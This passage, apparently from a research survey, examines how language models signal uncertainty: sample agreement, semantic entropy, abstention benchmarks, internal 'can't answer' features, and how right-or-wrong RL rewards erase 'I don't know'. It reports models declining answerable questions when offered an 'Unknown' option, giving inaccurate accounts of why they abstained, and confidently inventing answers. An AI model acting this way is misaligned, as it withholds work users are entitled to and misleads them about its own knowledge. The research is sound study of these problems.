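In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several versions of three small models to reason at different lengths. The most common answer was right on more problems in versions that wrote more, but at the longest lengths individual samples also differed from it more often. On a 2024 mathematics competition, one version of Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 24.7% accuracy with about 6,600 tokens per reply, while a version that wrote over 12,000 tokens averaged 19.5%. Low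 agreement on a long calculation can therefore mean that the model often makes mistakes along the way rather than that its most common answer is doubtful.

### Voting and semantic entropy

Researchers used agreement between samples before anyone had a theory of its calibration. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models solve each problem many times with step-by-step reasoning, then took the most common final answer. They reasoned that many valid solutions lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes are less likely to lead to the same wrong one. With 40 samples per problem, this method raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and the other three models in the study also improved.

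The team also tried weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that solution. This scored 74.1%, slightly below the plain vote, because the model gave its solutions very similar probabilities. The agreement between solutions thus contained information that the probability of any one solution did not.

Voting uses the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues later measured. A single sample may be wrong more than half the time while the vote is almost always right. But voting only works when a program can compare the final answers, as it can with numbers, and it always returns the most common answer, even if only a small share of samples gave it.

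Semantic entropy uses the same samples to decide whether to trust an answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten samples per question and put two replies in the same group if each implied the other. They then computed the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of group i. The entropy is zero if every sample has the same meaning, and it rises as the samples spread over more groups. In the birth-year example it is 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four groups. Unlike agreement, it depends on the whole answer distribution and not just the largest group.

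Semantic entropy was meant to catch what the team calls confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The team measured how well entropy detects errors using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an older method that treated different wordings as different answers.

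Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong when they differ only in how specific they are. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a probable confabulation. A test on birth years would need a rule for such cases, since "1931" and "March 1931" don't conflict.

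Farquhar and colleagues tested only post-trained models on these tasks, so post-training doesn't always destroy the signal. But Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models and only 0.51 on post-trained ones. These results are hard to reconcile. The two studies used different models, and Huang and colleagues describe resampling only questions that the model had answered confidently and wrongly. If their entropy scores also come mainly from confident answers, a poor result would be unsurprising.

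Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, found intermediate results. With five samples per prompt, the entropy of the answers scored between 0.64 and 0.80 on two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models. It was best at detecting failures to follow formatting rules (0.96) and much weaker on multiple-choice questions (0.66) and mathematics (0.68). Agreement therefore still carries some information in post-trained models, but how much depends heavily on the model and the task.

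### Consistent mistakes

Neither voting nor semantic entropy can detect an error that a model makes every time, such as a wrong birth year that many websites have copied. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues expected their theory to fail on TruthfulQA because its questions are chosen to have popular wrong answers and so don't resemble ordinary training text.

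Samples can also agree on wrong answers that aren't common misconceptions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) found that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. A much larger study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 people on a graduate computing course. The questions were graduate-level science (four options each) and competition mathematics. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy, but the rank correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match.

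The largest model, GPT-4.1, had at least 80% agreement between samples in 77% of the science results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini answered the same questions less consistently but was right about as often. Both are post-trained models from 2025, so these figures don't contradict the results for base models and may not hold for current models.

Some of the agreement in Ding's study didn't come from knowledge. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 of the science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of them. The model chose option D too rarely, whatever D contained. A few of the questions may also have had wrong answer keys. A bias towards certain letters can't produce agreement on an open question about a birth year, because the question has no lettered options.

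A second model is a better check on some tasks than on others, because different models sometimes make the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got the same 15 science questions wrong, and on 10 of them they picked the same wrong option. Chance alone would produce about five matches, given how often each model picked each letter. In programming, by contrast, *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that individual models often repeated the same faulty program but that different models usually failed in different ways.

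Consistency is also ambiguous when a model abstains. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that reliably answers "I don't know" has low entropy, just like one that reliably gives the right answer. Anyone using entropy to detect errors has to separate abstentions from answers first.

### Reading the agreement on a single question

Lowering the temperature raises the measured agreement between samples. *HACK* (2025) found that Mistral models produced some hallucinations with high certainty at a temperature of 1, and more of them at 0.5. The calibration results for base models apply at temperature 1, but many applications use lower temperatures. Agreement of 80% at 0.7 is therefore weaker evidence than 80% at 1.

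Taking only a few samples exaggerates agreement when a model is guessing. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays, each date gets about 0.3%. But with five samples, the lowest possible agreement is 20%, because a date that appears once makes up a fifth of them. Taking more samples reduces this error but requires more computation, and Nakkiran and colleagues did not study how to make their method efficient enough for everyday use.

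Even an exact measurement of agreement would not show whether a particular answer is right, and the errors may be concentrated in one subject. Suppose a model has 70% agreement on each of 100 questions. Half are about capital cities, and it gets 90% of those right. The other half are about obscure people, and it gets 50% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, which matches its agreement, so it counts as calibrated, but someone who asks it only about obscure people will get wrong answers half the time.

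## Where "I don't know" comes from in training

The base model in the birth-year example answers "unknown" in 40% of its samples. "Unknown" gets its probability the same way a year does, from how often such a word follows text like the prompt. So unlike the same reply from a person, which would normally mean that they don't know, it doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the information.

### "Unknown" as one more continuation

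Genealogical tables often list a birth year as "unknown", but the answer sheets of pub quizzes almost never do. A base model trained on both should give "unknown" a fair amount of probability when the prompt looks like a row in such a table and very little when it looks like a quiz, even though it has the same information about the person in both cases.

"Unknown" can also be a fact the model has learned. Many texts mention that nobody recorded the exact date of Shakespeare's birth, so a model that answers "unknown" to that question is repeating what those texts say. A model that copies writers' abstentions will still tend to abstain more where it has learned less, because writers leave more blanks for obscure people and models also learn less about them.

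In 2025, researchers at Anthropic showed that the format of a prompt alone can determine whether a model produces a guess or an "I don't know". They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual conversation markers, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays in the normal chat format, the output was an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of him. The weights were the same both times and contained no information about him.

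Telling a model that it can refuse to answer has a limited effect if the model has only been pretrained. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao et al., 2023) tested three such models on unanswerable questions, including some with false premises or invented concepts. The prompt said that the models could refuse, and they refused to answer 2% to 28% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set.

### Abstention through the stages of post-training

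To find out which stages of post-training change this, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, compared a base model with versions of it saved after each stage. The comparison is part of a larger test of 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, plus answerable ones for contrast. The questions fall into six types:

| Type | Example |
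|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale | What is the current audience score of a series' latest season? |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor of today? |
| Underspecified context | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to major in science? |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? |

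The main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification, adding a caveat and correcting a false premise also counted as abstaining. A smaller language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

The benchmark mainly measures whether a model detects a problem with the question, which is a different skill from detecting a gap in what it has learned. None of its six question types quite matches the birth-year case, in which other people know the answer but the model hasn't learned it. "Answer unknown" covers questions that nobody can answer. The stale questions come closest, because their answers changed after the models' training data ended.

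The base models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The later versions came from Tülu 3, an openly published post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. It consists of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Averaged over all datasets, the results were:

| Stage | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
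|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Recall tended to rise on most types of question during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. But on questions with underspecified context it dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, which probably explains why the smaller model's average hardly moved at that stage. The later stages did not make up the loss. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples included too few questions with missing context. Meta's own post-training of the 8B model also helped less with missing context than with unknown answers or unclear intent.

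Reinforcement learning then lowered average recall by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. It used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check, and the researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers affects how a model handles questions that have none. The drop is small, and it comes from one training recipe. Some of the earlier gains may come from practice on similar questions, because Tülu's training data included the training half of CoCoNot, a dataset whose test questions are part of the benchmark.

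The base models' scores are hard to interpret. A recall of 44% is well above the refusal rates that Zhang and colleagues measured. The questions and models differ, and the broad definition of abstention probably also raises the figure, because it counts caveats and counter-questions that a base model may produce without any tendency to decline.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a much larger drop in two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning. Recall was 46% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, compared with 66% for the Llama model it was built from. For s1.1, it was 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the model it was built from. One question was how fast the top of a sliding ladder was falling, but it left out the ladder's length. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing and tried a few guesses, then picked one of the four options anyway.

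Developers made both models by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models, so these drops aren't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. The test also cut off long reasoning and added the words "Final Answer", which may have encouraged a definite reply. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason by reinforcement learning, had a recall of 66%, about the same as most of the ordinary chat models. Size also made little difference. The 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model scored 66%, 64% and 68%.

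### Teaching a model to decline what it gets wrong

Developers can use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to say "I don't know", but the examples have to match what that particular model knows. Someone who writes "I don't know" as an example reply is describing their own knowledge, and the model may know more or less than they do. Zhang and colleagues argued that the usual examples always supply an answer, even to questions the model can't answer, and so teach it to answer whether or not it knows.

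R-Tuning starts by having the pretrained model answer every training question once. The correct answer to each question then goes into a training set, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on this set teaches the model to answer and to state whether it is sure, so an application can withhold the unsure answers. In a variant, the model learns to abstain because an expression of uncertainty replaces the unsure answers in the training set.

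Asking a model each question only once is a crude test of what it knows. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and the method would then label the question as known. Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling questions by how much the model's answers disagreed. They drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, computed the entropy of the answers, and marked the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure. A model trained on these labels learns to signal in a single reply how much its samples disagree.

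The results on subjects outside the training set were mixed. The researchers scored each model on how well its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 100 as a perfect score. On factual questions, LLaMA-13B scored 64 after ordinary fine-tuning, 77 after R-Tuning and 81 with the entropy labels. The smaller LLaMA-7B did better with ordinary fine-tuning, at 78, than with R-Tuning (75) or the entropy labels (76).

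R-Tuning had a far stronger effect on the unanswerable questions. The three models refused 87% to 99% of them, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But every question in these sets was unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. False premises and invented concepts may also be easier to detect than a missing birth year, because the question itself looks odd.

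Meta used a similar idea in a commercial-scale model, Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the developers took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. They then sampled several answers from the model and had it grade them against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the model wrote a refusal, which became the training example. Their stated principle was that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add new facts.

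### The "can't answer" circuit

Training of this kind would be easier if the base model already had an internal sign of what it knows. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a sign in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

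They then used sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one kind of input. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One unknown-name feature responded to the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the matching known-name feature responded to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine".

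The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also affected the chat model's refusals. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma 2 chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Developers had trained the Gemma and Llama chat models to refuse when they lacked knowledge, and Ferrando and colleagues concluded that this training probably used a mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

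In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the mechanism that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline questions. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model leans towards declining before the content of the question has any effect. Features for unfamiliar names are also active by default and add to this tendency. When a question asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball". The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate the known-name features, so the model apologizes instead of answering.

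The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Many of the changes also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers believe they found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues also used very strong changes, but they checked them against random features.

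This mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-name features, which suppressed the apology. The model declined to answer when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) makes a similar point in its subtitle, that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". A model may therefore be most likely to make up a birth year for a moderately famous person, whose name would be familiar enough to switch off the default apology even if the model never learned the year.

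### When the prompt offers "unknown"

Post-trained models can also decline questions they can answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic questions, each with some premises and a statement that was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third possible answer, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4-nano answered 62% of one question set correctly without the option but abstained on 69% of the same set with it. On ordinary four-option questions in science, medicine and other subjects, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

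Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean". The models picked these almost as often as "Unknown", and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The researchers took this as proof that the extra option matters regardless of its meaning. But the models were still instructed to judge whether each statement was true, false or undetermined, so matching the random word to "undetermined" was a sensible reading of the prompt.

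The third option also makes the task harder. In one question, the premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is either a human or a phone. GPT-5.4-nano had to judge the statement that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. It reasoned that nothing forced him to be an iPhone and chose the uncertain option. The right answer was "false", which the model gave when it had only two options. Failing to find a proof is a good reason to answer "false" when there are two options, but with three the model has to complete the disproof. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from unfinished disproofs.

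To see how many abstentions concealed an answer, the researchers returned to the questions on which the models had abstained and required them to choose true or false. The models were right 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, and α is the share it knows, then

0.66 = α + (1 − α) / 2

which gives an α of about 32%. By this estimate, about a third of the abstentions hid an answer that the model had. The figure varied from about 5% to 67% between models and question sets, and for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder set the accuracy was no better than chance.

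Ling and colleagues call 32% a strict lower bound, but their test doesn't support that. The follow-up prompt told the models to pay more attention and assured them that they could reason the question out, so some of the correct answers may have come from a more careful second attempt. A model would also score 66% if partial evidence led it to lean toward the right answer on two thirds of the questions, without being sure of any.

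The models' own explanations for abstaining were unreliable. Every question had an answer, but when asked whether they had abstained because the question was too difficult or because it was objectively unanswerable, the models answered that it was unanswerable at least 94.6% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to strengthen the effect. In the base version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, adding the "unknown" option raised the log-odds of that answer against the two real answers by 5.4, which multiplies the odds by about 220. The increase was 11.7 after supervised fine-tuning, but only 0.6 in a version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The base model's large increase fits the idea that the prompt can make "unknown" a more likely continuation, although the word starts from a very low probability when the prompt doesn't mention it.

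In Google's Gemma 4 family, the smaller post-trained models abstained more than their base versions when the prompt offered the option. The gap nearly disappeared in the two largest models, partly because the larger base models abstained more. Post-training also made the smaller models more accurate, even though they declined more answerable questions.

These were logic questions, and a model can't work out a birth year from premises. The researchers also report that the commercial models, which they accessed through a partner company, performed very differently from the public versions. The exact percentages may therefore not carry over, but the wording of the prompt very likely affects factual questions too. Kirichenko and colleagues got both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain more often just by adding instructions that described when not to answer, and the models rarely abstained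 too much.

### Which abstentions reflect ignorance

The commercial models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on questions whose premises left the answer open, compared with 34.5% on answerable questions. How reliably an "Unknown" indicates an open question depends on the mix of questions. If half are open, about 71% of the "Unknown" answers fall on those. If only one in ten is open, about 78% of them fall on answerable questions.

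When a model answers a factual question with "I don't know", that is better evidence of ignorance if training has linked such answers to the model's own errors, as R-Tuning and Meta's method try to do. It is also better evidence when the question is about an unfamiliar name, since the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to unfamiliar names. A base model's "unknown" is much weaker evidence, and so is any model's choice of an "unknown" option offered in the prompt.

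Sampling again with a different prompt can help tell the cases apart. Suppose a tester rewrites the birth-year prompt as a quiz, and "unknown" almost disappears. If the remaining samples split 50%, 33% and 17% between the three years, the model had no settled answer. If 95% of them give year A, the model already favoured that answer, whether or not it is correct, and the original 40% of "unknown" samples probably came from the format of the prompt.

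## Why right-or-wrong rewards remove "I don't know"

A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "unknown" earns the same as a false birth year. Students lose nothing by guessing on an exam marked this way. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any test-taker, abstaining is never the best reply if the grader gives no credit for it.

### The proof

Suppose a question has a finite list of possible replies, and the grader gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other reply. The test-taker doesn't know which reply will earn the point, but can assign each one a probability. Since at least one reply on the list must earn the point, at least one answer has a positive probability of being right. Its expected score equals that probability, so giving that answer scores higher on average than abstaining, which always scores 0.

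Even a tiny chance of being right gives a guess an expected score above 0. Someone who knows nothing about a person's birthday and names a random date has an expected score of 1/365, or about 0.003.

A guess beats an abstention only if it has some chance of being right; otherwise both score 0. The proof also requires that some answer other than "unknown" can earn the point. If the answer key for Shakespeare's exact date of birth lists "unknown", then "unknown" is the correct answer, and a right-or-wrong reward encourages it.

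In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues imagine two similar models. One always indicates when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while the other guesses when unsure. The second has higher accuracy because some of its guesses are right.

The proof identifies the best reply but doesn't show that training leads a model to it. Reinforcement learning works in small steps, and each step depends on the replies the model currently gives.

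### One training step

Suppose A is the right year in the birth-year example, and each of the four replies (A, B, C and "unknown") is a single choice with its own raw score, or logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, just as it does with token scores. Researchers call this model a softmax policy, since "policy" in reinforcement learning means the probabilities of the available actions.

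The average reward r̄ is each reply's probability times its reward, added up, which here is 0.3, the probability of A. Training tries to increase it by adjusting the logits. If the logit of reply i rises by a small amount ε, that reply's probability rises by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ε, and the probability of every other reply j falls by pᵢpⱼε. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

push on reply i = pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

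where rᵢ is the reward for reply i. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, call this quantity the update signal. In the example it comes to:

| Reply | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.21 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
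| "unknown" | 0.40 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.12 |

Adding these pushes to the logits once would raise A from 30% to about 37% and cut "unknown" from 40% to about 35%. B and C together would lose less than two percentage points. "Unknown" gets the same zero reward as B and C, and its negative push is the largest only because it is the most common of the three.

If B were right instead, the push on "unknown" would be −0.08, and if C were right, it would be −0.04. In general, the push on "unknown" is minus its probability times the average reward, so it can never be positive. If none of the three years is right, the average reward and every push are 0.

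The probability of "unknown" can still rise for a while. Suppose a wrong year has 90%, the right year 5% and "unknown" 5%. The first training step lowers the wrong year's probability so much that both other replies gain a little. But as the right year's probability keeps growing, the probability of "unknown" falls too.

### Scoring a group of samples

The training program has no access to the model's full answer distribution, so it estimates the pushes from sampled replies. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Rad, Filom and colleagues, *Rate or Fate?*, 2026). Replies with positive scores become more probable, and those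 with negative scores become less probable.

A typical group of eight samples from the birth-year example might contain two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer therefore scores +1.73, and each of the other six replies scores −0.58, whether it gives a false year or says "unknown".

If all eight samples fail, every reward and every score is 0, and the model learns nothing from that question. In the example, this happens about 6% of the time. If the right year had a probability of 1%, all eight would fail 92% of the time.

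The remaining 8% of groups contain at least one lucky guess. If one sample is right and the other seven are abstentions, the guess scores +2.65 and each abstention −0.38. So on questions where the model should abstain, most groups have no effect and the rest make it abstain less.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) examined groups of responses sampled from two chat models on two sets of factual questions. Among groups that mixed abstentions with other responses, the most common kind contained only abstentions and wrong answers. These groups could teach a model to prefer "I don't know" to a false answer, but a right-or-wrong reward gives both 0.

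### The limit set by a KL penalty

Many training recipes also penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training then maximizes

Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the starting model's probability for reply i, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. This means that rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) must be the same for every reply, and rearranging gives

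pᵢ ∝ qᵢ × exp(rᵢ/β)

A real question has only one right answer, but the model meets many questions that look alike to it. Suppose that on questions like the birth-year one, its first choice is right half the time, its second a third of the time and its third a sixth of the time. The expected rewards for A, B and C are then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the expected reward for "unknown" is 0. With β = 0.1, the formula gives:

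| Reply | Starting share | Multiplied by | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 148 | 87% |
| B | 20% | 28 | 11% |
| C | 10% | 5.3 | 1% |
| "unknown" | 40% | 1 | 1% |

"Unknown" starts as the most common reply but almost disappears, even though A is wrong on half of these questions. This idealized result assumes that the model can set the four probabilities freely and that training continues until nothing more can be gained. Real training stops after a limited number of steps.

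However, β = 0.1 is a fairly strong penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values between 0.001 and 0.05 for training on human preferences. At 0.05, the formula gives "unknown" a probability of less than 0.01%.

Che and colleagues derive the same kind of result for the choice between answering and abstaining. If each question had its own adjustable logit, the log-odds of answering would settle at their starting value plus the expected gain from answering, divided by β. With no penalty for errors, the expected gain is the probability that the answer is right. Suppose the model starts by abstaining 40% of the time and β is 0.1. Training would lower that rate to about 20% if the model's answer had a 10% chance of being right and to 38% if it had a 1% chance, and would leave it at 40% if it had no chance.

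If training could treat each question separately, a fairly strong KL penalty would therefore keep the model abstaining on questions it has almost no chance of getting right. A weak penalty would not, if a guess had any chance of being correct. At β = 0.001, a 1% chance of being right multiplies the odds of answering by about 22,000.

The penalty also acts more slowly when abstentions are rare. Che and colleagues show that its effect includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.24 when a model abstains 40% of the time and about 0.01 when it abstains 1% of the time. The reward's effect includes the same factor, so the final balance doesn't change. But a model that has almost stopped abstaining would relearn it slowly, even if the developers changed the reward.

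### Why the effect spreads to questions the model can't answer

Training can't treat each question separately, because the same weights produce the replies to all of them. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out what this implies for GRPO. When a model chooses between two kinds of reply, a group of n samples on one question is expected to push the log-odds of that choice by an amount proportional to

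(n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (difference in average reward)

where h is the probability of the first kind. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The update then shifts the same choice on other questions, by an amount that depends on how far those questions rely on the same weights.

With answering as the first kind of reply and abstaining as the second, the birth-year question contributes 7 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.84 towards answering. If abstentions fell to 1% and the answers were still right half the time, it would contribute only 0.03. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the difference in average reward is positive when the model's answers are sometimes right and zero when they never are, so no training question pushes the model towards abstaining. Questions that it sometimes gets right push it towards answering every question, including those it always gets wrong. *To Answer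 or to Abstain* (2026) says that the standard binary reward "fundamentally fails to supervise the abstention action".

How far the effect of training on familiar names spreads to unfamiliar ones depends on the model. If the model used entirely separate weights for the two, the training might not change how often it abstains on unfamiliar names. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "can't answer" features do distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but they feed into a shared choice between answering and declining, so training on familiar names could affect both.

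Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar effect in two small models that judged whether Python functions were correct. The models earned a reward for answering "buggy" if they also gave an input on which the function failed, and a smaller, guaranteed reward for answering "correct". When the expected reward for attempting to find a bug was three times the guaranteed one, one model labelled only 45% of the correct programs "correct", and the other only 52%. Answering "buggy" never earned a reward on those programs, so the models must have learned to do it from the buggy ones. Training can remove "I don't know" even more easily on questions the model can't answer, because it earns no more than a wrong answer.

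The same problem occurs in games. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the example of a program that must walk down a corridor and descend a staircase. "Descend" is useless everywhere in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. Because the program uses the same weights in both places, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, before the program has ever reached it. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of descending there falls exponentially. The program can still earn a reward for descending if it reaches the staircase, whereas a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards never earns one for abstaining, whatever the question.

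Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 19,200 factual questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. Abstentions disappeared early in training. Qwen had abstained on 32.5% of the test questions before training and abstained on none afterwards. It also stopped abstaining on three sets it hadn't trained on, including one of biomedical questions, where it had abstained 21.8% of the time.

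Qwen gave wrong answers to 44.5% of the NaturalQuestions test before training and 63.0% after. Llama had abstained only 6% of the time before training, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because its accuracy rose by more than its abstentions fell. Right-or-wrong training therefore doesn't always produce more false answers, but it stops the model from abstaining on the questions it still gets wrong.

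Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers also took abstention to 0% in both models, so this isn't unique to reinforcement learning.

The loss of abstention can be hard to reverse. In one version of the experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama entirely with the right-or-wrong reward, then switched to one that gave credit for abstaining on questions where every sample failed. The abstention rate stayed at zero. The model no longer abstained during training, so the new reward had no abstentions to reinforce.

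A related problem affects models that use tools such as search engines and calculators. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues tested models on tasks for which no suitable tool was available, and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased tool hallucination. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have such a strong effect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it lowered abstention by only one or two points in the open Tülu 3 recipe.

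### The "hallucination tax"

In the best-known experiment on this effect, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*) trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Two were base models, Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had pretrained with a focus on mathematics. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already gone through post-training. Each model received a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one or a refusal. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

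The researchers then tested the models on three sets of questions that have no answer. The first contained 600 school-level word problems that people had labelled unanswerable. The second, SelfAware, contained 1,032 factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?". The third contained 246 competition problems that the researchers had made unanswerable, for example by removing a necessary detail.

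Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The models' average refusal rates over the three sets were already low before training, between 0% and about 20%. After training, most of the individual rates were 2% or lower.

One altered problem described a list of consecutive whole numbers with one erased, and gave the average of the rest. In the original, the list starts at 1, but the altered version left this out. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed, with no basis in the problem, that there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

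The strict scoring may have made the models look worse than they were. A refusal counted only if "I don't know" appeared in the final answer box, so a model that pointed out the missing detail but still put a number in the box would count as having answered. Base models in particular may have failed to follow the required format, so their low refusal rates before training don't necessarily mean they overlooked the missing detail.

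### Adding unanswerable questions to the training data

To fix this, Shi and colleagues rewarded the model for abstaining on some questions. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite training problems so that the problems no longer had an answer. It could delete a key fact or make it vague, introduce an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentioned, or remove the question. On these problems, the model being trained earned 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. The reward for ordinary problems stayed the same.

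In the main comparison, unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the training data. The table gives percentages after ordinary training, followed by those after training with the unanswerable problems:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
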